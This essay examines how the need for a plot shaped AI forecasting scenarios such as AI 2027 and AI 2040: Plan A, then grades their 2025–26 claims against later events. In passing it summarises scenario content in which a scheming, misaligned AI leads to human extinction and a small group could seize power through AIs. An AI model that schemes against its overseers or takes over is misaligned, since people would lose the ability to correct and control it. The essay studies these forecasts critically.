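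Finally, a story needs a setting where someone makes decisions. The viewpoint in *AI 2027* follows whoever has the power to decide, moving from OpenBrain to the White House in February 2027 and then to the Oversight Committee in October. Rodriguez and Cox describe the same team's *AI 2040: Plan A* as centering on a deal between two governments. If familiarity alone had determined the setting, both stories would probably have stayed in the lab.

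So the authors' belief about where decisions happen seems to explain the setting better than their familiarity with labs does. But Kokotajlo could have formed that belief by working at OpenAI, or he might have joined OpenAI because he already held it. His published accounts don't make clear which came first.

### A pitch for one company?

In *AGI Probably Not 2027*, the online critic SE Gyges read OpenBrain as OpenAI and the scenario as a version of OpenAI's business plan. OpenBrain's rivals fade from the story, and then the government gives their chips to OpenBrain. China's AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American one has a chance of being safe, so worrying about safety and wanting America to win amount to the same thing. SE Gyges knew that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, but argued that someone can disagree seriously with a company about one matter and still share most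 of its assumptions, including an exaggerated idea of how much computing power matters.

In the discussion of the critique, one reader objected that OpenBrain isn't an alias for OpenAI, but admitted that casual readers could easily think it is. SE Gyges has argued that the company's identity matters anyway, because Google, for example, would be much more likely to use a greatly improved model internally and much less likely to sell it directly to the public, which would change the plot.

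The charge is weak as a claim about the authors' motives, because few companies would commission a story like the race ending. In it, OpenBrain ignores its own safety researchers, tells the President there is no reason to stop while it is winning, and builds the AI that leads to everyone's death. The claim about the story's effects is harder to dismiss, and Kokotajlo partly shares it. He told Sun that he worried about AI companies using *AI 2027* in pitches to investors, and citing China and less careful competitors as reasons to cut corners on safety. But he thought they would have found another excuse without it, and that the benefit of warning the public was much greater than the harm.

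One of the *AI 2027* authors disagreed with most of the critique but answered a reader's related complaint that the story was oddly flattering to President Trump and Vice President Vance. The author said that even the slowdown ending largely depicts "an incompetent, bumbling government" that corporate lobbyists and chief executives have captured, and apologised that this hadn't been clear.

The text does contain evidence of capture. In February 2027, for example, the President decides against nationalising OpenBrain on the advice of tech industry leaders. But the story mostly presents such decisions as they look to the officials making them, whose reasons seem sensible at the time. No reporter, senator or rival executive calls this capture. Because of this viewpoint, readers may have missed one of the authors' own forecasts.

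The same reader thought life in the story stays too normal, as if the authors had put respectability ahead of accuracy towards the end. The author largely agreed, and replied that superintelligence would probably change the world in many ways nobody has imagined, and that the team couldn't include what it hadn't imagined but perhaps should have warned readers more clearly. This explains the missing surprises well, but not why expected changes, such as mass automation of office work, also get so little space.

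### "Background extras"

The Inference review recommended reading *AI 2027* both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI labs' intellectual culture. It objected that the scenario gives every country except America and China only a background role, and called this "a Bay Area bubble view".

The reviewer argued that labs have to turn their models into products to pay for research, so other countries will know more about what AI can do than they do in the story. The reviewer also argued that the great powers have a strategic reason to avoid secrecy, because a country that knew it was uninformed about AI would be alarmed. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee is "jubilant" at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. The reviewer thought that real leaders would be frightened by this prospect, because a rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike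 first.

The scenario's figures give this objection some support. In August 2027, countries other than America and China have about 20% of the world's AI computing power, twice China's share. That computing power is presumably spread across many countries, none of which has a leading AI project, so it wouldn't make any of them a third superpower. But a group of countries with that many chips, together with Taiwan, which makes most of America's chips, could have a lot of bargaining power. In the story, European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause, but the summits achieve nothing.

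A defender of *AI 2027* could answer that diplomacy takes months, and that by then the labs are making years of progress in weeks. The dispute therefore depends on how much research speeds up. The allies would have hardly any time to act at the pace *AI 2027* predicts, but years at the pace the reviewer expects.

### Individuals and institutions

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offered another way to judge a viewpoint in *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones* (Scientific American, 2019). She distinguished psychological stories, in which the characters' personalities explain what happens, from sociological stories, in which institutions, incentives and norms shape the choices people make. Viewers of a sociological story can imagine themselves making the same choices, even in a villain's place. *Game of Thrones* could kill its apparent hero at the end of its first season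 and continue, because the struggle for power didn't depend on him. Tufekci thought the last season abandoned this approach when it explained a queen's turn to mass murder by a sudden impulse and bad genes.

She saw the same problem in technology writing, which concentrates on the personalities of people such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. She thought their personalities mattered, but that replacing any of them wouldn't change the results dramatically unless the business models, regulations and political pressures around them also changed.

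*AI 2027* does fairly well by this standard until October 2027. It identifies its characters by their positions rather than their names, and a different President or chief executive would face the same pressure from DeepCent. But it lacks a range of institutions. *The Wire*, Tufekci's other example, gave whole seasons to a dockworkers' union, the schools and the press. Giving *AI 2027* more characters with richer personalities wouldn't fix this, because the reader would still see events from inside the same few institutions.

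The slowdown ending depends much more on individuals. The committee would reverse its decision if two members changed sides. A month later, several people could seize power through the AIs, but nobody does, partly because some of them "aren't sociopaths" and partly because the others fear betrayal. *AI 2027* attributes the good outcome partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles". The committee also has a rule that lets every member see the others' conversations with the AIs, which is the kind of rule Tufekci would want stories to notice.

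Tufekci bases her argument on her reading of television and technology journalism, and she assumes that institutions can restrain the people who run them. A small group with sole control of a superintelligence might escape most of those restraints, and the character of its members would then matter more than that of today's chief executives.

### The same years seen from elsewhere

Kokotajlo himself praised Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* for covering politics and ordinary people's lives alongside the technology and alignment, the problem of making AIs do what people intend. Like *AI 2027*, it goes through the future period by period, but it covers a decade more than the main events of *AI 2027*, and alignment turns out to be soluble. This leaves more of the story for what people do once machines can do their jobs.

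Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, looked at AI from the perspective of the financial markets in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has passed 10% and the stock market has fallen by more than a third from its peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI, those workers have cut their spending, and companies with falling sales have responded by replacing more workers. The crisis doesn't depend on stolen model weights or a scheming AI. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the stock market is in a historic boom in August 2027.

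*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario in which AI spreads slowly because businesses need years to customise it, check its security and train their staff. When the promised economic transformation doesn't arrive, private investors lose patience and stop funding huge new training facilities. The pace of AI therefore depends on purchasing departments and investors, who have almost no part in *AI 2027*.

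The forecasts differ roughly as their viewpoints would suggest. The main danger is an AI with the wrong goals when the story is told from the lab, and lost income and bad debts when it is told from the markets. A think tank that follows adoption suggests the technology may stall before either danger arrives. But a viewpoint outside the lab doesn't always lead to a slower forecast, since Citrini's crisis comes within about two and a half years of publication.

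The viewpoints may not have caused these differences. A forecaster who already expects AI to automate research within two years has good reason to set the story in a lab, as does one who expects slow adoption to set it in an office. The writers also had different jobs and readers, and a handful of scenarios chosen for their contrasting settings would differ anyway.

One team retelling the same events from another position would give better evidence of how viewpoint shapes a forecast. The *AI 2027* team could keep its dates and its assumptions about AI research, but write October 2027 from the office of a senator who has just subpoenaed OpenBrain's alignment team. The writers might find that the senator could do nothing before the vote, which would mean the original viewpoint left out little of importance. But if they found that the hearings might well delay the vote, they would have to change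 the forecast without having learned anything new about AI.

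## What does the need for an ending add to a forecast?

A forecast written as a story needs an ending, and that ending is another prediction. A survey respondent can name the year of a breakthrough without predicting what follows, but a storyteller whose scheming AI has reached the committee room has to say what happens next.

In *The Sense of an Ending*, the literary critic Frank Kermode (1967) explained the need for an ending with the example of a clock. People say that a clock goes "tick-tock", although they supply the difference between the two sounds themselves. Hearing the second sound as an ending gives the time between them a shape. Kermode cited experiments in which listeners could accurately reproduce the gap within such a pair of sounds but couldn't readily grasp the gap between one pair and the next, even when it never varied. He treated tick-tock as a small model of a plot. In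 a long novel the ending may be a thousand pages away, and everything before it has to happen as if that ending were certain to come.

A forecaster who writes a plot has to reach an ending even if the evidence doesn't extend that far. The ending also affects what comes before it. Kermode thought a plot has to get rid of mere succession, in which events just follow one another, and this is all that a chronicle in White's sense offers. Slow progress and inconclusive hearings might be very likely in 2028, but they are hard to keep in a story about whether humanity survives.

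Kermode also discussed people who took their endings literally. When the world didn't end in the year 1000, some Christians decided that they should have counted from the death of Christ, which moved the date to 1033. The sociologist Leon Festinger sent students into a sect that expected flying saucers to rescue it from a cataclysm, and most members responded to the failed prediction with new calculations. Kokotajlo's revision of his AI forecast was different, because he moved his median in response to an argument, almost two years before 2027 began. AI forecasters would be more like these believers if their dates kept passing and no evidence could persuade them to give up the ending itself.

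### The years after the evidence runs out

Measured trends support *AI 2027* mainly up to the end of 2026. In its race ending, humanity dies in mid-2030, so about two-thirds of the period it covers comes after the better-grounded part. All the events that resolve the story happen in those later years.

The date of the ending is especially weak. "Mid-2030" looks as precise as the dates for 2026 but has far less support. AI 2027 says that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long. If it took more than three and a half times as long, superintelligence would arrive after the month in which the story has it exterminate everyone. The ending could still be right about what a misaligned superintelligence would do.

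Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* avoided this problem by stopping early. He later wrote that he had "chickened out". *AI 2027* cites the earlier piece's successes, including its predictions of export controls on chips and $100 million training runs, as a reason to take the new scenario seriously. Those successes all come from a text without an ending. They are good evidence that Kokotajlo can forecast a few years of AI development, but little evidence that he can forecast an AI takeover, because he didn't publish the part of the draft that contained one.

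The team continues anyway because, it argues, writing out the whole scenario reveals questions and connections its members would otherwise have missed. It compares the exercise to the American military simulating a war over Taiwan. This is a good reason to write an ending, and perhaps to publish it, since the consequences people most want to know about come late. But it is a reason to treat the ending as an exploration, and the ending has the same dated headings and confident tone as the chapters based on measured trends.

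The need for an ending favours outcomes that settle the story's main question. In one of AI 2027's two endings humanity is dead by 2030, and in the other it is spreading through the solar system. A future in which people in 2030 are still arguing about whether their AIs are safe would make a poor ending because it leaves that question open, but it isn't obviously less likely than either.

### Two endings written for different reasons

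The *AI 2027* team wasn't aiming for a particular outcome in the race ending, but it had already seen one way the story could end before it started again from scratch. The team added the slowdown ending because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. This took several attempts and was harder, according to a footnote, because the team was "trying to get it to reach a good outcome" from a difficult situation.

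The race ending is therefore a forecast of what would probably happen next, while the slowdown ending explores whether and how things could still turn out well. A believable slowdown ending shows that a route to a good outcome exists, but little about how likely it is. If a writer discards nine routes because they end badly and keeps the tenth, the discarded drafts are evidence that good routes are rare. The team hasn't described its failed attempts, so we don't know whether that happened here.

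The difficult start may have affected how quickly OpenBrain solves alignment in the slowdown ending. The committee votes in October 2027, and by April 2028, six months later, OpenBrain has a superintelligence it can trust. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that solving the problem would probably take more than a year. If people did all the research themselves, he wasn't sure that even a decade would be enough. He found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could solve it in a few years.

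He may have become more pessimistic in the 15 months after *AI 2027* appeared, and the scenario attributes the good outcome partly to luck. Still, a happy ending from that starting point requires a fast solution. DeepCent is two months behind at the time of the vote, so if OpenBrain took three years to make its AI safe, the story would need another way to stop China from overtaking OpenBrain. The six months could be an honest estimate of what is possible with a lot of luck, but the plot would have required a similarly short time whatever the team believed.

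The hopeful ending is also less happy than it looks. Alexander, who co-wrote it, summarised the scenario's outcomes in *Introducing Plan A* as "oligarchy or extinction". Rodriguez and Cox likewise describe the alternative to extinction as an irreversible concentration of power. But the hopeful ending finishes with people leaving for the stars, so a reader could easily think the good side had won.

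### Does the plot need alignment to be possible?

One online reader, treating *AI 2027* as science fiction, argued that it assumes people can align a superintelligence because this makes a better story. If alignment were impossible, the reader wrote, there would be only two outcomes: people build superintelligence and die, or they don't build it and survive.

This would be a distortion if the authors privately thought alignment was impossible, but Kokotajlo doesn't seem to. When Rodriguez asked him whether people would solve it with enough time, he answered "Yes, probably", if they carried out Plan A really well. The team also finished a story that ends in extinction before writing one in which alignment succeeds.

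The story also probably wouldn't be duller if alignment proved impossible. If OpenBrain's researchers gradually discovered that nobody can align a superintelligence, while DeepCent refused to believe them and kept building, the plot would have plenty of conflict and an obvious turning point. The reader is right that neither ending considers whether alignment might be impossible, and a probability for that would have been useful. But the story's assumption that people can align a superintelligence fits what the authors believe, though its assumption that they can do it in six months fits much less well.

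### Plan A and its chosen ending

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project started from an outcome it wanted and worked out how to get there. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't credited as a co-author, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario's America is wise "by narrative fiat".

China's agreement to a joint slowdown has to be believable, though, and Alexander says the team put a lot of work into justifying it. The team argues that China shares many of America's fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit it. The team also supposes that inspectors can find about 98.5% of existing chips and that China breaks the agreement by secretly using the rest to train a military AI, which would need more than a decade to become decisive. The slowdown can't last much longer than that, so the rule about believable rivals does restrict the plot here.

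The rule is looser at home, because "America" includes the President, Congress, the courts, voters and several competing companies. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the plan needs political leaders to accept, by 2028, that AI and the rivalry with China are a single problem. The commenter also thought the plan omitted an important possibility, a government takeover of the AI companies, for which there are strong political motives. The team can legitimately leave this out if it thinks a takeover would be a bad choice, since America makes only good choices in the plan. But Plan A then describes what could follow from wise government without forecasting how America would come to be governed wisely.

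By the mid-2030s, the plan also depends on American politics handling mass unemployment and enormous growth well. The team's answer, which Alexander calls an "excuse", is that trustworthy AI forecasters advise voters and politicians, show them which policies would work, and revive a stagnant political system. This prediction about technology accounts for the good judgement that the story had previously just assumed.

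The superintelligence in *AI 2040* arrives in the title year partly because a sixty-year wait would stall the story just before its ending. The team estimates that by about 2040 people might be confident enough in their AIs to hand over final control of things like nuclear weapons. In the story, the AIs begin an intelligence explosion fairly soon after that, but Alexander writes that this is "just for narrative flow", his clearest admission that the story's needs affected the timeline. He thinks the dangers of waiting would have shrunk by then, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure they had solved everything, people should let them have it.

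The team also cut part of the ending. They moved the material on what people do with superintelligence, including how people auction off galaxies, to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that it would put off policymakers in Washington. This affects what readers see more than what the team claims, since anyone can read the supplement.

Plan A is not dishonest, because its authors call it a recommendation. But a reader who finds every step convincing might overestimate the chance of its ending. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Multiplying the 5–20% by the remaining 85% gives a chance of about 4–17% that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Overall, Kokotajlo thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

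### General Hackett's war

*AI 2027* compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go. In 1978, Sir John Hackett, a retired British general who had commanded NATO's Northern Army Group, published *The Third World War*, a narrative of such a war that gives dates for its events. It sold about three million copies. In the book, the Soviet bloc attacks in August 1985, NATO barely holds, nuclear weapons destroy Birmingham and Minsk, and a coup in Moscow ends the war and the Soviet empire.

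Hackett's drafts survive, so historians have been able to compare them with the published book, which nobody outside the team can do for *AI 2027*. In *General Sir John Hackett's The Third World War*, Michaels (2016) reports that in an early version Soviet bloc forces occupied West Germany and reached the French border in as little as four days. Two years later NATO landed an army, as on D-Day, and the Soviet Union then collapsed. Retired American and West German generals told Hackett that publishing this would undermine public confidence in NATO, and he wrote more optimistic versions.

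The historian Adam Seipp, who also worked from Hackett's papers, gives much the same account in the US Army War College's War Room. He quotes a letter in which Hackett wrote that "the object of a cautionary tale is to make children behave better", and that it fails if it only terrifies them. In a podcast, *Past Visions of Future Wars* (Seipp, Bruscino and Granieri, 2020), Seipp said that Hackett privately thought the published book far too optimistic. The book therefore differed from what Hackett believed, but the recorded reason was its effect on the public rather than the needs of the plot.

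Hackett changed the course of the war a great deal between versions but kept its final result. Michaels found that the Soviet Union collapses in every version, including those without nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Record, a military historian who reviewed the 1982 sequel in Reason's *The Empire Disintegrates*, wrote that the original manuscript ended with NATO's decisive defeat and that Hackett dropped its last 30,000 words. The two accounts based on the archive contradict this, since both have NATO fighting its way back in the early version.

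Michaels complains that writers too often build scenarios around an end state they have already chosen. He also notes that Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* ends its war with a coup in the Kremlin, as Hackett's book does. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China's government also falls to a coup, though a bloodless one. A coup is a convenient ending because it removes the enemy government without anyone having to conquer a nuclear power. Real governments sometimes fall to coups, but a forecaster whose scenario ends with one should check whether it would be there if the story could stop earlier.

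### When the end is easier to predict than the route

The Soviet Union did collapse, in 1991, without a world war. Hackett was wrong about the year and nearly everything that led up to the collapse, but he was closer to the truth about the final outcome. One success proves little, especially when he would also have wanted that outcome. But it shows that a forecast can be least accurate in the middle, contrary to the assumption so far that forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go.

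*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, includes a long story about an AI called Sable. On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they defend the story's ending by arguing that an endpoint is predictable when almost all pathways lead to it. They write that ten or a hundred stories would have made the case better, but they lacked the time and space. They set the story close to the present partly because that was "much easier to write", and say they are uncertain whether such a situation will arise soon.

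The principle is correct, and roulette is a clear example. Suppose a woman starts with $100 and bets $1 on red each spin until she has $200 or nothing. On a wheel with a single zero, she wins each bet with probability 18/37. Her chance of doubling her money before losing it all is 1/(1 + (19/18)^100), or about 0.4%. We can therefore predict that she will almost certainly go home with nothing, even though we can't predict how her money will rise and fall over the thousands of spins this usually takes.

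That prediction holds because the odds are against her on every spin, she can't return once she has lost everything, and she keeps playing. If she went home after 100 spins, she would have a better than one-in-three chance of being ahead. The equivalent conditions for AI would be a danger that is present whichever company leads and whatever its safety team does, a result that nobody can reverse, and developers who never stop. Extinction is certainly irreversible, but people disagree about the other two conditions, and a story can't settle that disagreement. The book's title makes one of them explicit with the word "if".

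The likelihood of each pathway also matters. If 95 of a hundred possible futures end in ruin and have a probability of 0.2% each, while the other five have a probability of 16.2% each, then almost all the pathways lead to ruin, but the chance of ruin is only 19%. A hundred stories by Yudkowsky and Soares would have a further weakness, because the two might make the same mistake in each.

This partly supports the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the book relies on parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence. The complaint is less damaging to the story itself because, as *Book Review* on Alexander's blog notes, the book presents it as just one example of how disaster might happen. The ending has to be justified by the argument that the danger is present on nearly every path, and the plausibility of Sable's story gives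 readers who reject that argument no reason to accept the ending.

This defence only partly works for *AI 2027*. Its two endings diverge when two committee members change their votes, so whether humanity survives in the story depends heavily on the path. Alexander's "oligarchy or extinction" suggests that both endings share a broader outcome, in which most people lose any say over the future. If the team thinks that nearly every route through a fast, secret race leads to that outcome, it could defend that claim without the vote or the coup, but it would still need separate evidence for the date.

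## Have the claims that served the plot fared worse than the rest?

If writing a story distorts a forecast, the claims its plot needed should fail more often than claims about the same period that were extrapolated from measured trends. Enough of 2025 and 2026 has passed to start checking this for *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like* is a useful comparison because it has hardly any plot, so it shows which mistakes a forecaster can make without one.

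### The record of the 2021 forecast

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander listed the best-known errors in Kokotajlo's forecast. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. He also expected a surge of AI-generated propaganda, which didn't appear. The first two events happened earlier than he predicted, so he evidently didn't date them too early to make the story more exciting.

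*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), an independent grading, covers 35 of his predictions.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The rows add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong, although the original's total row lists 8 partly right and 6 wrong. The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, so the individual verdicts are rough. They felt that Kokotajlo's technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society, and that he had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

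Kokotajlo reviewed his 2021 forecast in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had overestimated how fast companies could build new chip factories and underestimated how many people would use chatbots. He had predicted hundreds of millions of users for 2026, and thought the real number was already in the billions. He also agreed that he had basically been wrong about propaganda. In the forecast, propaganda and censorship get steadily worse until, by 2026, American liberals and conservatives use entirely separate technology. This was the biggest miss, and it is also the part of the chronicle most like a plot, since each step depends on the one before.

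His explanation, though, amounts to a failed political extrapolation and has nothing to do with storytelling. In 2021, many technology companies leaned left and moderated content accordingly, and he assumed they would keep doing so and use AI to do it. Instead, several stopped, and some changed sides. He also told Collier that he was still unsure how large the effect of AI propaganda had been, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results.

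So a forecaster whose predictions had little plot to serve still seems to have been less accurate about society than about technology. Most of the plot claims in *AI 2027* concern governments and companies, so we should expect them to be less accurate than its forecasts of benchmark scores, even if the story didn't distort them.

### Eleven claims from AI 2027

The table lists claims for 2025 and 2026, plus one for January 2027 that has already been tested. Two of the claims are implied by what the story leaves out rather than stated outright.

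| Claim | Type | Date in the story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Trend | Mid-2025 | Missed: the best score was 74.5% |
| Leading lab has annualised revenue of $18 billion | Trend | Late 2025 | Right: about $20 billion |
| Leading lab is worth $500 billion | Trend | June 2025 | Late: October 2025 |
| Data-centre spending reaches $400 billion a year | Trend | 2025 | About right |
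| Chinese models are about six months behind | Trend | Mid-2026 | About right: four months or more |
| One American lab leads by 3–9 months | Plot | Late 2025 | Wrong: 0–2 months |
| China starts to nationalise AI research | Plot | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
| The military contracts directly with the leading lab | Plot | Late 2026 | Right in outline, and early |
| A lab withholds its best model from the public | Plot | January 2027 | Right in outline, and early |
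| No law binds the leading labs | Plot, by omission | Through 2026 | Wrong, though the laws are mild |
| Public opposition has no visible effect | Plot, by omission | Late 2026 | Wrong locally |

AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It estimated that measured progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The 65% figure is an average across categories, used to stop computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 quantitative predictions, from dominating. A plain average over the individual predictions gives 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70–90%.

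The accuracy of the forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, depends heavily on how it is measured. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That score was 88% of the predicted score, but the improvement was only 19% of the predicted improvement. The plot probably didn't cause this error, since respondents to a forecasting survey, who had no plot to maintain, made a similar one, as AI Futures Project points out. They expected a best score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%.

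The claims about money have done better. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' capital spending for 2025 at about $410 billion, though not all of that went on data centres. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo wrote in the comments on an article at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, that revenue had risen above what the story predicted. Lifland added that valuations were now roughly on trend.

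The story's claim that AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026 is too vague to put in the table. Its more specific claim, that the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, has some indirect support. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

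Any grading of this kind favors trend claims, because they can earn partial credit when a benchmark score is close or a company reaches a valuation four months late. A claim that a government will start to merge its country's AI companies can only be right or wrong.

### The leader that didn't pull away

In their February grading, the authors put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. Kokotajlo, who had already conceded this point to Harms, thought the lead would probably widen again within a few years, since such a close race is unusual.

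By late 2026 this hadn't happened, at least among publicly available models. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of ordinary progress, similar to the lead the story gives OpenBrain. Fable 5.2's lead lasted about a week. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

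The prediction of a single leader is therefore wrong for 2025 and 2026, but it could still be right for 2027. Companies keep some models private, so one could have a larger lead even though the released models are tied. Anthropic may also be starting to automate research, which the authors expected to widen the gaps between companies. If its rivals aren't speeding up as much, it could still pull ahead.

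### Laws and votes

The 2025 and 2026 chapters of *AI 2027* don't mention any new AI law, though an omission is only a weak prediction. The scenario mentions state laws only in a footnote to the 2027 chapters, as something the White House could override as a favour to OpenBrain.

Three states have passed such laws, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes all of them. California's, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026), it will be the first to require annual independent audits,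 starting in 2028.

The reporting rules in these laws matter to the plot, which relies on a leaked memo. Under New York's law, a real OpenBrain might have to tell state officials about its evidence of scheming within three days, so the government could find out without a whistleblower. The rule would apply only if the evidence counted as a critical safety incident, and it isn't obvious that circumstantial evidence would. None of these laws stops a company from training whatever it likes, so a defender of the story could still say that meaningful regulation is missing.

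*AI 2027* dismisses the courts as slow and deferential in a footnote. That claim is also about 2027, so it can't be settled yet, but an early case went against it. In February 2026, the Defense Secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge blocked the designation within about two months (FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Update*, 2026).

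In the story, the public marches in Washington in 2026 and achieves nothing. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centres. Political Wire (November 2026), in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, reported that the industry lost almost everywhere. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B (November 2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which the story's protesters never mention. A company that loses one site can often build at another, so these votes may hardly slow AI down, but they show that people can obstruct the labs without support from anyone in Washington.

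*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the authors' biggest predictive error was in the other direction. They expected public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds, to rise, but the survey measure they chose hadn't risen at all. They suspect the measure was poor, since AI does seem much more prominent than a year earlier. Taken at face value, though, the survey result means the public in the story worries about AI more than the real public does and achieves less.

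### China hasn't woken up

The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", is the best place to compare the two kinds of claim because it makes both about the same country in the same months. The measured claims have held up fairly well. In August, the authors wrote that the story's figure of 12% for China's share of the world's AI computing power still seemed reasonable. The story has a six-month gap between the best Chinese and American models. The authors put the gap at about four months on Epoch AI's index, which they think understates it.

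The event the chapter is named after, the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects, hasn't happened. The authors say they aren't experts on China, but would probably have heard by now if it had. Early in 2026, bettors in a small play-money market on the forecasting site Manifold, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026*, put the chance that the Communist Party would nationalise AI research at 9%. They gave a 70% chance to another of the story's claims for that year, that the leading lab would have $45 billion in revenue.

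This is roughly what one would see if the plot had distorted the forecast, or if the authors had thought in April 2025 that nationalisation was unlikely by any particular date but more likely than the other ways for China to catch up. The traders also had most of a year of extra news, in which China had shown no sign of nationalisation.

The same chapter contains a mistake that works against the plot. In it, OpenBrain is already secure against major criminal groups, but the authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI have reached that level, except perhaps in protecting model weights. If real labs are easier to break into than OpenBrain, the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027 becomes more plausible.

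### Events that came early

Two of the plot claims in the table have done surprisingly well. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, more than a year before the story's Pentagon turns to OpenBrain. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws. In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself in January 2027, partly for similar reasons. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who contributed to the original timelines research, expected slower progress than the authors did and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, FutureSearch described the parallels with reality as unnerving.

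The matches between the story and real events are loose. In the story, the military and the lab work together quietly, but the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in public, and the President told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, while OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. Anthropic also published its evaluation of Mythos, whereas in the story only a few hundred people know what Agent-2 can do. Anyone comparing a long story with an eventful year will find some resemblances, and FutureSearch admitted that there was no way to measure how many of a story's details had come true, or how closely.

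*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) is more systematic. Its creator, who has no connection with the authors, follows 53 predictions. By April 2026, he or she had rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as untestable so far. Most capability predictions were behind schedule, while those about safety, security and government were doing better. If that pattern held, it would be nearly the opposite of what the distortion theory predicts.

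This pattern rests on very few cases, however. Only three of the 53 predictions are ahead of schedule. The main one is Mythos finding thousands of unknown security flaws. The tracker counts this under security, but it is surely a capability, and moving it would weaken the pattern in both categories.

### How much can eleven claims settle?

In the table, three of the five trend claims came out about right, compared with two of the six plot claims. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about 39% of the time, because the trend claims get three or more of the five successes in 181 of the 462 possible combinations.

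The score also changes with small sorting decisions. The six-month Chinese gap could count as a plot claim, since the plot depends on a close rival. Trend claims would then lead, two out of four to three out of seven. Without the two claims made only by omission, the score is three out of five against two out of four.

In all four plot failures, the story had fewer independent actors than the real world turned out to have. It had one leading American lab instead of several, one emerging Chinese project instead of many, no legislatures that acted, and no voters who won anything. Both successes were acts by organisations the story was already following. The need for a small cast may therefore have hurt the forecast's accuracy more than the need for exciting events, although a pattern noticed after the outcomes are known deserves less trust than one predicted beforehand.

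A forecast without characters can contain the same mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that makes an argument instead of telling a story. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, so Aschenbrenner also seems to have expected too few serious competitors. Perhaps people who have worked at the leading lab tend to overestimate how far ahead it will stay, whatever format they write in.

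Comparing hit rates can't show whether the story distorted the plot claims or whether those claims were just harder to predict. If the authors privately gave Chinese nationalisation a 25% chance by mid-2026, its absence was the most likely result and isn't evidence of distortion. A proper test would need the authors' own probabilities for the plot claims, which they haven't published. The events that most resemble fiction, the theft, the leak and the vote, aren't due until 2027.

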